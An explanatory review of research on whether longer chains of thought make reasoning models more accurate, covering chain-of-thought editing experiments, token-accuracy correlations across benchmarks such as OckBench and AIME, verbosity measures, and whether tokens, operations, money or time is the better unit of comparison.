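Researchers have to change the text to find out whether the text itself does harm. Feng and colleagues changed the chains of thought behind wrong answers to the competition problems, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet find an abandoned line of reasoning in each one, cut the text off right after it, and had the original model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the failed attempt deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

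Deleting the failed attempt raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points. The largest gain came from deleting the last failed attempt in DeepSeek-R1's answers, which raised success from 9.7% to 23.8%. Summarizing that attempt instead raised success almost as much, to 22.6%. For the first failed attempt in gpt-oss-120b's answers, deletion raised success from 28.1% to 36.4%, but a summary raised it only to 29.5%.

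This is good evidence that wrong turns make later errors more likely. The question and the opening of the answer stay the same, so neither the question's difficulty nor the quality of the opening can explain the difference. The effect may be smaller across all answers, because the failed attempts all came from answers that ended up wrong. A model may recover more easily from the wrong turns in its successful answers.

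The experiment also doesn't show that the models should have stopped sooner. In every version, the model kept reasoning after the edit, with no limit on length. Even with the failed attempt left in, it reached the right answer 10% to 28% of the time. The harm came from the content of the earlier text, and removing that text helped without reducing the model's token budget. This may be part of why restarting from short summaries worked so well in the *Reasoning Cache* experiments.

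The study that sampled DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME 2024 suggested two ways a very long answer goes wrong. Sometimes the model starts down a wrong path and keeps trying until it gives up. At other times, it finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it while checking and ends with a different one. Stopping sooner could help only in the second case. The study gave an example of each but didn't establish how common either is.

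In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found that longer chains of thought tended to contain a larger share of false statements. They report a correlation of −0.576 between tokens and accuracy on Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents next to trees on a grid. Accuracy here means the share of correct statements within the chain of thought, such as where a tent must go. The correlation covers 85 solved puzzles, so every final answer was right, and the result doesn't show that longer answers were more often wrong.

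The 85 solutions come from three models and four grid sizes. Berdoz and colleagues attribute the correlation mainly to difficulty, since larger grids take more tokens and leave more room for mistakes. Grid size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still −0.32 among the smallest grids and −0.77 among the largest. Errors may also have caused some of the length, because a model that misplaces a tent has to use tokens to find and undo the mistake before it can solve the puzzle.

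### Long answers mean different things for different models

Zhai and colleagues compared four models on 150 MATH-500 problems, with three answers per problem. They sorted each model's 450 answers into ten equal groups by length.

| Model | Accuracy of best group | Accuracy of longest group | Average length of longest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% | 4,525 words |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 words |
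| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% | 7,074 words |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 84.4% | 8,898 words |

Researchers conclude that a long answer from DeepSeek-R1 or R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a sign that the model is having difficulty with the problem, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking write long answers by default. Qwen3's longest answers were correct 84.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for its next-longest group.

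Truncation could explain much of this contrast. The researchers capped answers at 8,192 tokens, which 4,500 words of mathematical reasoning can easily fill, so many of the longest answers from DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may have been cut off. Qwen3's longest answers averaged more than 8,192 words, so the cap apparently did not apply to that model in the same way. The groups also mix different problems, and harder problems will have lowered the accuracy of the longest answers.

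A second test better supports the idea that some length is just habit. Zhai and colleagues took correct answers, cut the chain of thought after each step and forced the model to answer there. They did this for all four models on GSM8K and MATH-500. In six of these eight combinations, the first step was enough for at least half of the answers. For QwQ-32B on MATH-500, an average of 91% of the steps came after the model could first answer correctly. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, this share was lower for every model, at 46% to 85%.

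Those later steps did no harm, since all the answers in this test were correct. But they make length a less reliable sign that a model is having trouble with a problem, because an answer can be long even when the model could have answered correctly near the start.

### Using length as a warning sign

Length can still help identify doubtful answers, whatever the reason for the correlation. In the invented example, a user who rechecked every answer of 10,000 tokens would check 41% of the answers and catch all the wrong ones. Cutting the model off at 8,000 tokens instead would save some tokens but lower accuracy by 8 points.

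Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method called short-m@k. It runs k attempts at a question in parallel, stops them all once m have finished thinking, and takes the most common answer among those m. With m = 3, it beat voting among all k attempts on the maths tests for the same number of thinking tokens, and was up to 33% faster. With m = 1, it did well on small budgets, but voting among all k attempts did better on larger ones for three of the four models.

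Feng and colleagues also used length to choose among 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem. Picking the shortest raised accuracy for most models, though not for gpt-oss-120b. Picking the answer with the smallest share of abandoned steps worked better, with gains of roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice. Unlike their editing experiment, this one doesn't test causation, although they describe the gains as causal evidence. A measure that is only correlated with correctness would work just as well for choosing among finished answers.

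Ballon and colleagues suggest capping the length of reasoning, especially for weaker models, whose long answers are rarely right. A cap can save money without losing much accuracy. It can raise accuracy only if the model would answer better when stopped at the cap than when left to finish, and a regression on finished answers can't test that. On the hard maths tests where researchers have lowered the cap, accuracy has usually fallen.

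Length is informative on average, but it isn't enough to determine whether a single answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) pools answers from three models and finds that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap substantially. A user flagging long answers would do best to compare each one with the same model's other answers to the same question. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, an answer of 15,000 tokens would be unusually long on an easy AIME problem but unusually short on a hard one.

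## Do models that spend more tokens outscore models that spend fewer?

Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, use far more tokens than conventional language models and score much higher on hard maths. Among reasoning models, average token use is a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation can be strongly positive, near zero or slightly negative, depending on which models are sampled.

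### Reasoning models against conventional ones

In early 2025, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft tested four conventional models and five reasoning models for *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. All nine have since been superseded. On AIME 2025, the conventional models scored 2.7% to 26.7%, and the reasoning models scored 44.7% to 78.0%.

For GPQA Diamond, the researchers published separate token counts for biology, chemistry and physics. The table shows their average, weighted by the number of questions in each field.

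| Model | Type | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | conventional | 280 | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | conventional | 370 | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | conventional | 420 | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | conventional | 680 | 47.7% |
| o1 | reasoning | 3,500 | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 5,000 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 5,800 | 72.0% |
| o3-mini, high | reasoning | 7,200 | 77.7% |
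| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | reasoning | 18,400 | 76.8% |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if the models come in the same order by tokens as by accuracy, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For these nine models, the squared differences between each model's rank by tokens and its rank by accuracy add up to 24, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 24)/(9 × (9² − 1)) = 0.80.

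Most of the 0.80 correlation comes from the gap between reasoning models and conventional ones. Among the five reasoning models alone, the correlation is 0.50, and more than one in five random orderings of five models would give a correlation at least that high. Among the four conventional models, it is −0.40. Any other difference between the two groups would correlate with accuracy in much the same way, so the 0.80 is weaker evidence than it looks that more tokens mean higher scores.

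Training is the likely explanation for the gap between reasoning models and conventional ones, and extra tokens without it don't close the gap on maths. When Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o five attempts at each AIME 2025 problem and counted the best, its score rose only from 7.3% to 13.3%. On GPQA, the same method raised its score from 48.1% to 74.2%, close to the best reasoning model's average. They take this to suggest that conventional models can often find a correct line of reasoning. But GPQA questions have four options, so five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time.

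Training a model to reason also doesn't help much if the model then spends few tokens. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested GPT-5.5 at several effort settings on a mix of maths, programming and science problems. With no reasoning effort, the model averaged 260 tokens and scored 26.0%. At low effort, it averaged 1,603 tokens and scored 75.0%. So reasoning models outscore conventional ones partly because they spend more tokens, but they have to have learned to use them.

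### Reasoning models against each other

On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58.7%, a difference of less than one question on a 30-question test. Balachandran and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens, and in their appendix they give the figure as ten times. On GPQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used almost four times as many tokens as DeepSeek-R1 and scored 3.8 points higher.

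Ballon and colleagues found that on Omni-MATH, o3-mini at medium effort beat o1-mini with reasoning of about the same length. Raising o3-mini to high effort added only about 4 more points. A reader who saw a chart of just o1-mini and o3-mini at high effort would probably credit the whole improvement to longer reasoning.

On the logic puzzles of Berdoz and colleagues, the most accurate of four models also used the fewest tokens. GPT-5 solved 54.3% of the puzzles with an average of 12,867 tokens, while Kimi K2 solved 43.8% with 36,343. DeepSeek V3.2 matched Kimi K2's overall score with 23,038 tokens. Among the three open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), Qwen3 235B used the fewest tokens, 19,001, and had the lowest score, 33.8%. Without GPT-5, the results would suggest that models that use more tokens tend to solve more puzzles.

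An even larger mismatch between token use and score appears in *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), which ran 16 models on everyday tasks in August 2026. Cohere's Command A+ used by far the most output tokens, over 10,000 on average, and scored 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 73%, and used about as many tokens as Claude Haiku 4.5, which averaged under 1,000 and scored below 50%.

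This is weak evidence about hard reasoning, because many of the tasks involve recognising things in pictures, such as bird species or clothes in a wardrobe. A model that can't see how many shirts are in a photograph won't gain much from thinking longer. The graders also marked a correct answer wrong if the model added any text to it, and failed any response that took over five minutes.

The correlation between tokens spent and accuracy tends to be weak across whole groups of models. *ThermoQA* (2026), a thermodynamics test, reports correlations of 0.07 on its easiest tier and 0.29 on its hardest.

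### How the choice of models changes the correlation

OckBench has one of the largest published tables of tokens and accuracy. It covers 30 models, two of them at several effort settings, which makes 37 entries. All of them answered the same 200 problems, of which 100 were maths, 60 programming and 40 science. Applying the rank correlation to different parts of the table gives very different results:

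| Entries included | Number of entries | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 0.13 |
| All except GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with no reasoning effort | 35 | −0.01 |
| Each model at its highest effort only | 30 | 0.17 |
| Proprietary models | 19 | 0.57 |
| Open-weight models | 18 | 0.25 |
| Open-weight models except Qwen3.5-9B | 17 | 0.48 |
| Entries that no other entry beats on both tokens and accuracy | 8 | 1.00 |

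Leaving out the two entries without reasoning removes the overall correlation. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 probably ran without extended thinking too, since they averaged only about 1,100 tokens, and leaving them out as well gives a correlation of −0.15. On the maths problems alone, the correlation is 0.19 with all 37 entries and 0.07 without the two entries without reasoning.

The correlation is higher among proprietary models alone, and among open-weight models alone, than in the full table. The median proprietary entry used 3,263 tokens and scored 75.0%, while the median open-weight entry used about 43,700 tokens and scored 56.5%. Combining the groups therefore mixes many accurate models that use few tokens with many less accurate models that use more, which hides the positive relationship within each group.

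The 0.57 for proprietary models partly compares the same models at different token budgets, since nine of the 19 entries are GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at different effort settings. Keeping only the highest setting of each of the 12 proprietary models lowers the figure to 0.42, which could easily be chance with so few models.

A single outlier can also change the correlation a lot. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 116,222 tokens and scored 21.5%, the highest token count and the lowest accuracy of any entry. Removing it nearly doubles the correlation among open-weight models.

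The way the entries are selected guarantees the perfect correlation in the last row. Analysts often draw a line through the Pareto frontier, the entries that no other entry beats on both accuracy and token use. An entry that used more tokens than another without scoring higher would not be on the frontier, so accuracy always rises with tokens along the line. Seven of the eight frontier entries here are settings of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

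The table probably shows larger gaps in token use than an ordinary test would, because Du and colleagues chose problems of middling difficulty on which the models' responses differed most in length. One figure also looks wrong. GPT-5.4 is listed as averaging 659 tokens on maths at high effort, fewer than at low (4,646) or medium (3,235). Correcting one entry out of 37 would hardly change the overall correlation, though.

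### Training recipes and verbosity

Two models can write very different amounts because their developers rewarded different things in training. A developer that pays for every token its users generate has more reason to penalise length than one that mainly wants a high benchmark score.

Du and colleagues tried two ways of changing the length of a model's responses without training it from scratch. In the first, they averaged the weights of two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one trained for long reasoning and one for direct answers, in a ratio of 6 to 4.

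| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.0% | 27,238 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.5% | 11,859 |
| 6:4 mixture | 20.0% | 12,092 |

The mixture wrote about as much as the direct version but scored 6.5 points higher. In the second test, a 7-billion-parameter model received further reinforcement learning with a length penalty that was stricter on easy problems. Its average length fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, while accuracy went from 14.5% to 15.5%. The one-point gain is too small to mean anything, but cutting about 17,700 tokens did not lower the model's score.

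Comparing different models mixes these differences in how much they tend to write with differences in ability. That is how model B, in the invented example near the start, could write more than model A and score lower, even though extra tokens raised the accuracy of both.

### Newer models can be longer or shorter

Release date can raise or lower the correlation between token use and accuracy. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that reasoning models' outputs were growing about fivefold a year. Over such a period, newer models tend to be both wordier and more accurate, which raises the correlation.

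Some later releases used fewer tokens than their predecessors. On OckBench, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens and scored 84.5%, while its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 7,481 and scored 83.0%. Du and colleagues describe the accuracy as nearly unchanged, but this is true only of the total. Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on maths and rose from 70% to 85% on science. The shorter reasoning may have lowered Opus 4.7's accuracy on maths, while other improvements made up for the loss elsewhere. With 100 maths problems and 40 science ones, chance could also explain much of both changes.

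The leading models of autumn 2026 show the same split. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of commercial models, reported on 1 September that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 66 on its Intelligence Index, against 62 for Fable 5. It used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put both models in the title at 53, with Astra using 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 using 78,000. Astra also scored 6 points more than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using fewer tokens. (Fable 5.1 didn't get worse in those eight days. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index, so the 66 and the 53 are on different scales.)

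Anthropic's new model scored higher with more tokens, while OpenAI's scored higher with fewer, so neither result generalizes to the other company.

Fable 5.1's effort settings help separate the effect of tokens from that of other improvements. From low to max, its token use on the whole index rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million, and its score rose from 58 to 66. At that average rate, using 1.7 times as many tokens would add about 2 points, half of the 4-point improvement over Fable 5. That estimate is probably too high, since the last step, from extra-high to max, added only one point. Artificial Analysis also found that at least one of Fable 5.1's settings matched or beat Fable 5's score without using more tokens. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better model, and a little from the extra tokens.

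Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that by November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The index covers much more than hard reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests, most of them of office work, programming or factual knowledge. It has no dedicated maths test, but it includes a version of HLE and the harder part of CritPt, the physics benchmark. A model's average tokens on the index may therefore reflect how it handles long office tasks more than how it solves equations.

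### Unequal effort settings

Rankings usually list each model at the effort settings the tester chose. Shortly before GPT-6.2 came out, the top entries on the Artificial Analysis index were Fable 5.2 at max, extra-high and high effort, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high. A correlation between tokens and scores across such a list would count Fable 5.2 three times and compare effort settings that have no common scale.

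The choice of setting can also exaggerate a difference in verbosity. In OckBench's most striking comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82.5% with 83,585 tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 82.0% with 3,177, a token ratio of 26 to 1. But DeepSeek's model was at its maximum setting and OpenAI's was at medium. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 90.0% with 13,271 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about 6 times as many.

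### Measuring verbosity directly

Testing models on questions that nearly all of them get right isolates verbosity, because differences in length then can't come from differences in success. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with five trivial knowledge questions and six maths problems, and added a set of logic puzzles. For each question, the company divided a model's token count by that of the proprietary models that used the fewest tokens, then averaged these ratios so that long answers didn't dominate.

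Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as proprietary ones, and up to 10 times as many on the knowledge questions. One exception was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was among the models that used the fewest tokens. On one AIME problem, it wrote 268 reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104. It reasoned in abbreviated sentences and rechecked its answers far less.

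Nous Research also changed a number in two of the maths problems to test whether models had been relying on memorised solutions, but the token counts barely changed. On the logic puzzles, models used many more tokens when a famous puzzle had been altered, and the most when the change made it unsolvable.

The main limitation is that the questions had to be easy. Nous Research left out AIME problems that would take some models past 30,000 tokens, and long reasoning is most likely to help on those problems. A model that wastes tokens on an easy question, such as naming the capital of Australia, may still use them well on a hard proof.

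Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took an approach that also works on questions models get wrong. They start from the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens and split it into three parts:

correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × completion rate × accuracy when complete / average tokens

The completion rate is the share of answers that a model finishes within its token limit. Models can have the same low result for different reasons. One may reach the limit before finishing, another may finish but answer incorrectly, and a third may answer correctly but use more tokens than it needs.

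CogniLoad is a set of puzzles about tracking several people through a series of changes. Of the 25 models tested on it, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, at 76% and 75%, but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini averaged 14,416. Gemini was usually right when it finished, and it lost accuracy mainly because it often hit the limit of 32,768 tokens for input and output together. A higher limit might well have raised its score, so a chart of accuracy against tokens could misleadingly suggest that its long reasoning had little effect.

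Because a program generates the CogniLoad puzzles, Kaiser and colleagues could also count the conditions and changes a solver has to process in each one. Dividing a model's tokens by this count measures its verbosity, adjusted for puzzle size. The result ranged from 13.7 to 127.0 tokens per condition or change. Some of those tokens may go to useful checking, so a lower figure isn't always better.

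Verbosity measured this way seems to be a fairly stable trait. The researchers also tested 14 open-weight models on four benchmarks with a related measure, which compares each answer's token count with that of the model that solved the same problem in the fewest tokens. The correlation between the models' verbosity rankings on any two benchmarks ranged from 0.43 to 0.79, with a median of 0.73. The median for accuracy rankings was only 0.34. A model that is wordy on one kind of problem will therefore usually be wordy on others, whether or not it solves them accurately. But verbosity can also depend on the test, since DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places between AIME and GPQA.

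## How do model size and the unit of measurement change the comparison?

A small model that writes many tokens can use less computation than a large model that writes few, because each token from the small model takes much less arithmetic. A chart of accuracy against tokens doesn't show this difference. Plotting accuracy against arithmetic operations, money or time instead can put the same models in a different order.

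### From tokens to operations

To produce a token, a model multiplies numbers by its weights and adds up the results. Each weight in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses to process one token. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a news report, lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token.

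A model with 30 billion active parameters uses about 1.2 × 10^15 operations to write 20,000 tokens. A model with 300 billion active parameters uses about 2.4 × 10^15 operations to write 4,000 tokens. The larger model does twice as much computation while writing a fifth as many tokens.

In OckBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for about the same score, but it may not have used more computation. By the same rule, DeepSeek's 83,585 tokens per question took about 2.2 × 10^15 operations. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5.4, but if the model has more than about 340 billion active parameters, its 3,177 tokens per question took more computation than DeepSeek's.

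The rule leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that relates each new token to all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) estimates attention's share of all operations for three open models at about 2% at 512 tokens, 12% at 4,000, 35% at 16,000 and over 50% at 32,000. Including attention at these shares raises the totals in the invented example to about 1.8 × 10^15 operations for the smaller model at 16,000 tokens and 2.7 × 10^15 for the larger model at 4,000. The larger model then does about 1.5 times as much computation, not twice as much.

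The rule also leaves out the input, although reading a token takes roughly as many operations as writing one.

### Can a small model make up for its size by writing more?

Prucs and colleagues compared 19 open models on three maths competition tests, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, using a fuller count of computation that includes attention and input. They concluded that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters can match models of over 30 billion by reasoning for longer, while still using less computation.

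Training may explain much of that result. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 76.7% on AIME 2025, while Gemma-3-27B, which was not trained to reason at length, scored 26.7%. Between two reasoning models from the same developer, the larger one scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 83.3% on AIME 2025 and 73.3% on the February 2025 HMMT, compared with 76.7% and 56.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

The "A3B" in the larger model's name means it has about 3 billion active parameters, so it probably needs less arithmetic per token than the 4-billion-parameter dense model. Prucs and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models generally gave the best accuracy for a given amount of computation. Their evidence comes from only two model lines, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so the advantage might partly reflect how their developers train them.

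Counting operations still flatters small models, according to Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*. While it writes, a model keeps a stored record of every earlier token, and the chip has to fetch that record from memory for each new one. Modern chips calculate much faster than they fetch, so this can take longer than the arithmetic. For a single attempt with a short prompt, their cost formula simplifies to

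cost = 2PL + (r + I)DL²

Here P is the number of active parameters, L is the number of tokens written, and D is the size of the record stored for each token. I is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one unit of memory, and r reflects how many attention calculations share each stored value. The first term is the simple rule from before, and the second covers attention and memory. Doubling the length of an answer doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

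Small models do badly on the second term because their records are large for their size. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its record of 32,000 tokens takes only about 2.3 times as much memory (8 GB versus 3.5 GB).

Sadhukhan and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models on AIME 2024 with different length limits and looked for the most accurate model at each level of resource use. When they counted only operations, every model size was the most accurate at some level. When they also counted memory, switching to a larger model was generally better than letting a small one write more, up to about 14 billion parameters. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were worth running beyond 10,000 tokens. For a series trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the threshold was about 7 billion parameters.

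These thresholds depend on the chip (Nvidia's B200), on serving many users at once and on the memory a model needs per token. Newer designs that attend to only part of the earlier text would have a smaller second term.

### Size as a confounder

Model size can confound the correlation across models because it affects accuracy and may also affect how much a model writes. The Qwen3.5 models that Du and colleagues tested on OckBench are an example of how much size can matter. The operation counts in the table are calculated with the simple rule, which excludes attention, and the costs cover output tokens for all 200 questions.

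| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per question | Operations per question | Cost of the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 116,222 | 2.1 × 10^15 | $3.50 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 43,364 | 0.26 × 10^15 | $8.70 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 23,554 | 0.47 × 10^15 | $9.80 | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 26,178 | 0.89 × 10^15 | $12.30 | 67.5% |

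Among the three mixture-of-experts models, the one that generated the most tokens scored lowest. Ranking the models by operations instead of tokens reverses their order, and accuracy rises with computation. Total size also rises from each row to the next, so neither pattern shows what would happen if one of these models generated more tokens.

The 9-billion-parameter model, the outlier in OckBench's full table, also used the most operations of the four. It averaged 200,282 tokens on the maths problems, which suggests that many of its answers ran until they hit a limit.

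Du and colleagues use the Qwen3.5 family to illustrate an "Overthinking Tax", in which a small model writes so much that it becomes more expensive than a large one. The smallest model did use more than twice as many operations as the largest, but by their own estimates it had the lowest bill. It was slightly cheaper even per correct answer, at about 8 cents against 9. Qwen3.6-27B, from the next generation, is a better example. It cost $35.40 and scored 52.0%, which made it both more expensive and less accurate than the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

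### Do larger models need fewer tokens?

The Qwen3.5 results suggest that larger models need fewer tokens. *ThinkBrake* (2025) also reports that larger models tended to write shorter chains of thought, although Qwen3-Next-80B wrote much more than the smaller Qwen3-32B.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found no such trend. They tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the reasoning of its full R1 model. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, and finding the number at a given position in a list. Each task came in 12 sizes, from 2 items to 500, with 100 problems at each size.

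The researchers assumed that accuracy falls exponentially as problems get larger:

chance of a correct answer = c + (s − c) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the number of items, and the curve falls from accuracy s to accuracy c. The scale ν (nu) measures capability, since a model with a larger ν can handle larger problems.

They fitted these curves with a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible values for each unknown as well as a central estimate. This one is hierarchical because it estimates each language model's ν together with a trend linking ν to model size. The trend helps to estimate the individual values, which can still depart from it.

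On addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. If accuracy fell exponentially from 100% towards zero, the smallest model would add 50 numbers correctly 15% of the time, and the largest 87%. We would expect an exponential curve if a model had the same chance, at every number, of making an error that makes the final answer wrong. That chance would be about 3.7% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest.

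Capability (ν) grew more slowly than the number of parameters (N). The estimated trend was ν ∝ N^0.69, with a 95% range of 0.53 to 0.85 for the exponent. Doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6.

The evidence is weaker on other tasks. For the bracket and odd-or-even tasks, the analysis fitted better when the level c could differ between models. At the recommended sampling setting, this version gave exponents of 0.07 and 0.25, and both ranges included zero. On long bracket problems, the larger models fell to about 50%, the score for guessing, while the smaller ones fell to nearly zero because they often gave no answer. Some of the gap between large and small models on these problems therefore comes from how often they gave an answer.

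To measure economy with tokens, Laber and colleagues looked at the average length of correct answers:

average length = A × (n / typical n)^α

A model with a smaller A uses fewer tokens on a problem of typical size. On the list-position task, A was almost unrelated to model size, with an estimated exponent of −0.03. By contrast, doubling the length of the list made answers about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. Across all four tasks, the researchers found no strong evidence that larger models used fewer tokens.

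This doesn't rule out a real difference. The 95% range for the exponent on the list-position task ran from −0.32 to 0.25. Over the full span of sizes, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that is compatible with the largest model using from 0.3 to 2.6 times as many tokens as the smallest. Five models are too few to narrow this range. The base models and their tokenizers also differ, as Laber and colleagues point out. And since all five models learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they may have copied the length of that reasoning.

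The conflict with the Qwen3.5 results may arise partly because Laber and colleagues measured only correct answers, while Du and colleagues averaged over right and wrong ones. Suppose two models each use 10,000 tokens when they succeed and 30,000 when they fail. A model that is right 80% of the time then averages 14,000 tokens, while one that is right 40% of the time averages 22,000. The weaker model looks much wordier, although it uses the same number of tokens as the stronger one when it succeeds.

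Counting only correct answers has a different bias. On large problems, a small model succeeds only occasionally, and its successes may be unusually short.

### One token may hold more text than another

Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same text can produce different counts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the new tokenizer could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6's from the same input. The price per token stayed the same, but *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville's analysis for OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, found that costs in customers' actual use rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts.

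On OckBench, Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.6. If its new tokenizer inflated that count by the full factor of 1.35, Opus 4.7 wrote about a fifth as much text.

Differences between tokenizers are too small to explain OckBench's largest gaps. Du and colleagues ran several mainstream tokenizers on one model's complete output and found that the token totals differed by at most 10%. However, they tested only that model's output, and the difference depends on the content.

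Token counts also vary with the language of the question. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) gave Claude and GPT models from late 2025 the same 25 school-test questions in 43 languages. At high effort, the input came to about 4.2 million tokens for Claude and 3.1 million for GPT, although different system prompts may explain some of the gap. Languages that required more tokens tended to have lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.48 for Claude and −0.34 for GPT. Shorter reasoning wouldn't necessarily help in those languages, because some of the extra tokens come from how the tokenizer splits the question.

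Researchers could make token counts comparable by recounting every answer with one tokenizer, but they need the full text to do so. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that Opus 4.7 omits its thinking by default, although users still pay for it. Artificial Analysis uses the counts that each provider reports, including those for hidden reasoning, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Outsiders cannot directly check these counts.

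A provider can also change the model behind a name. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did this during the study. When the researchers reran 20 earlier prompts with the same settings, the reasoning was 4 to 5 times shorter. A token count without a date may therefore describe a model that is no longer available.

### Computation that the output count misses

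When a model uses tools, the program it calls does some of the work. For example, a model might write 50 tokens of code that checks a million cases. The output token count includes the code but not the computation it runs or the results, which the model receives as input.

For tasks like these, reading can take most of the model's own computation. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that model, lists 8 billion active parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. If the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000, it uses about 1.8 × 10^15 operations, 91% of them for reading. (Providers can store text they have already processed, so re-reading the same history at a later step costs less.)

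A token count also doesn't show how the tokens were divided among attempts. Ten attempts of 10,000 tokens and one attempt of 100,000 both produce 100,000 tokens. But in the formula from *Kinetics*, the attention and memory terms grow with the square of each attempt's length, so their total is ten times as high for the single long attempt. The ten short attempts can also run at the same time and finish in about a tenth of the time.

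Looped models can do more computation without writing more tokens, because they send each token through some of their layers repeatedly. *LoopCD* (2026) describes one called Huginn, which has two layers at the start, four that it repeats 32 times, and two at the end. It stores 8 layers but computes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 for each token, so applying the simple rule to its stored parameters would understate its computation about 16-fold.

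*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes training that lets a model use more loops on hard inputs than on easy ones, so two tokens from the same model can take different amounts of computation. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which a model writes down only one of every several steps and does the rest inside the loop. A short chain of thought from such a model could represent a long calculation.

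### Tokens, operations, money or time?

The best unit depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Horizontal axis | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much does this model write to reach this score? | A token's size and computation differ between models |
| Operations | How much computation does this score take? | Outsiders can't calculate it for most proprietary models, and it ignores memory |
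| Money | What will a user pay for this score? | Companies set prices and can change them |
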